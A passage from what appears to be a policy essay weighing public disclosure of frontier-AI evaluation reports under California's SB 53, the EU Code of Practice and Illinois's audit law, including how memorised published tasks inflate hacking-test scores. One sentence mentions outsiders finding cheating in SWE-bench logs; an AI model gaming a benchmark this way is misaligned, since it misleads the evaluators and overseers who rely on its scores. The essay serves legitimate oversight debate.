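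Publishing the tasks can spoil the test. Suppose the developer publishes 20 of its 200 hacking tasks with solutions, and its next model memorises them during training. If the new model is no better at hacking, it will still complete about 55 per cent of the other 180 tasks, and its score will be:

(20 + 0.55 × 180) / 200 = 59.5 per cent

The rise of 4.5 percentage points comes entirely from memorization. The developer could avoid this by dropping published tasks from later tests, but it would have to write replacements.

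Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as the tools and prompts they use to bring out a model's full ability, which a rival could copy from a complete report. However, readers mainly need to know the test conditions, such as that the model had web search and four hours for each task, and the developer can disclose those without releasing its code. Both state laws allow redactions for trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a redaction is justified, because they would need to see the redacted text.

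Publication may also make companies less frank. A safety team that expects its doubts to appear in the news may express them more cautiously, or management may decide not to run a test that could produce an embarrassing result. California's law is vulnerable to this because it requires summaries only of assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so a developer that plans fewer assessments has less to publish. But the developer must also publish the framework, which lets critics see what is missing. The EU's Code is less vulnerable because signatories must test for four specified risks and give officials the full report whether or not the public sees a summary.

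Supporters of publication reply that the usefulness of confidential reports depends on the officials who read them. The AI Office's small evaluation unit may miss problems that outside researchers would find. Outsiders found cheating in the published logs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, but those logs were far more detailed than anything SB 53 or Measure 10.2 requires. An outsider who knows only that a model "showed considerable ability" has no evidence to check. Outsiders also cannot compel a developer to answer questions, so publication can supplement a regulator but not replace one.

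Customers and researchers also want to compare models, which they can do only if developers report how they ran their tests. If one developer's model completes 55 per cent of its hacking tasks and another's completes 40 per cent, the second developer may just have used harder tasks. Describing the methods would reduce the risk that such figures mislead people, which is a fair objection to publishing them. Withholding the figures would leave customers to rely on advertising.

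There is also a political argument for detailed public reports. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53, which followed the governor's 2024 veto of a broader bill, as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the hope that disclosure will provide the information needed for future AI policy. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If disclosure is meant to inform policy, politicians as well as researchers would need more than a general assurance in each report. A legislature deciding whether to restrict models that can hack company networks would learn more from scores and test conditions than from a developer's statement that it considers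 the risks acceptable.

### Between secrecy and full publication

The EU could adopt California's rule on redactions. A signatory would publish its Model Report with the sensitive passages removed and a short reason for each removal. The rule might work better in the EU, because the AI Office already has the full report and could compare the two versions. If the developer had removed the score of 55 per cent as a "trade secret", officials would see that immediately. The drawback is the extra work for the developer and for the AI Office, which is already short of staff.

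A developer can also publish its methods without the test items. Canada's AI safety institute gives similar advice for secret datasets. For the hacking test, the public version might give:

- the number of tasks and who wrote them
- the tools, time limit and attempts allowed
- the scoring method
- the score with and without safeguards, with a margin of error of seven percentage points on the 55 per cent
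- two or three old tasks that the developer no longer uses.

This would let readers judge whether the test was reasonable and roughly compare it with others. They would still have to trust that the developer ran the test as described.

Vetted researchers could check that by reading the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a scheme for giving vetted researchers data from the largest online platforms. The Code's Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators access to models on the market but does not mention the developer's own transcripts. It would matter a lot who chose the researchers, since a developer might avoid its strongest critics. The researchers would also need the right to publish their conclusions, as evaluators have under Measure 3.5.

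Delayed publication suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. A developer that releases a model in March 2027 could describe the two bypasses in March 2028, once it has fixed them and replaced the model. Instructions for making a chemical weapon would still be dangerous after that delay. Customers deciding in 2027 whether to use the model need the scores and methods then, so the developer should publish those at release.

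Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The public receives a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In New York, a State Senate bill introduced in May, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also proposed outside verification.

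An auditor can read records that the developer would not publish. But the Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor might confirm that the developer ran the promised hacking test without checking whether the 55 per cent result was correct. The audit and safety framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect a year earlier.
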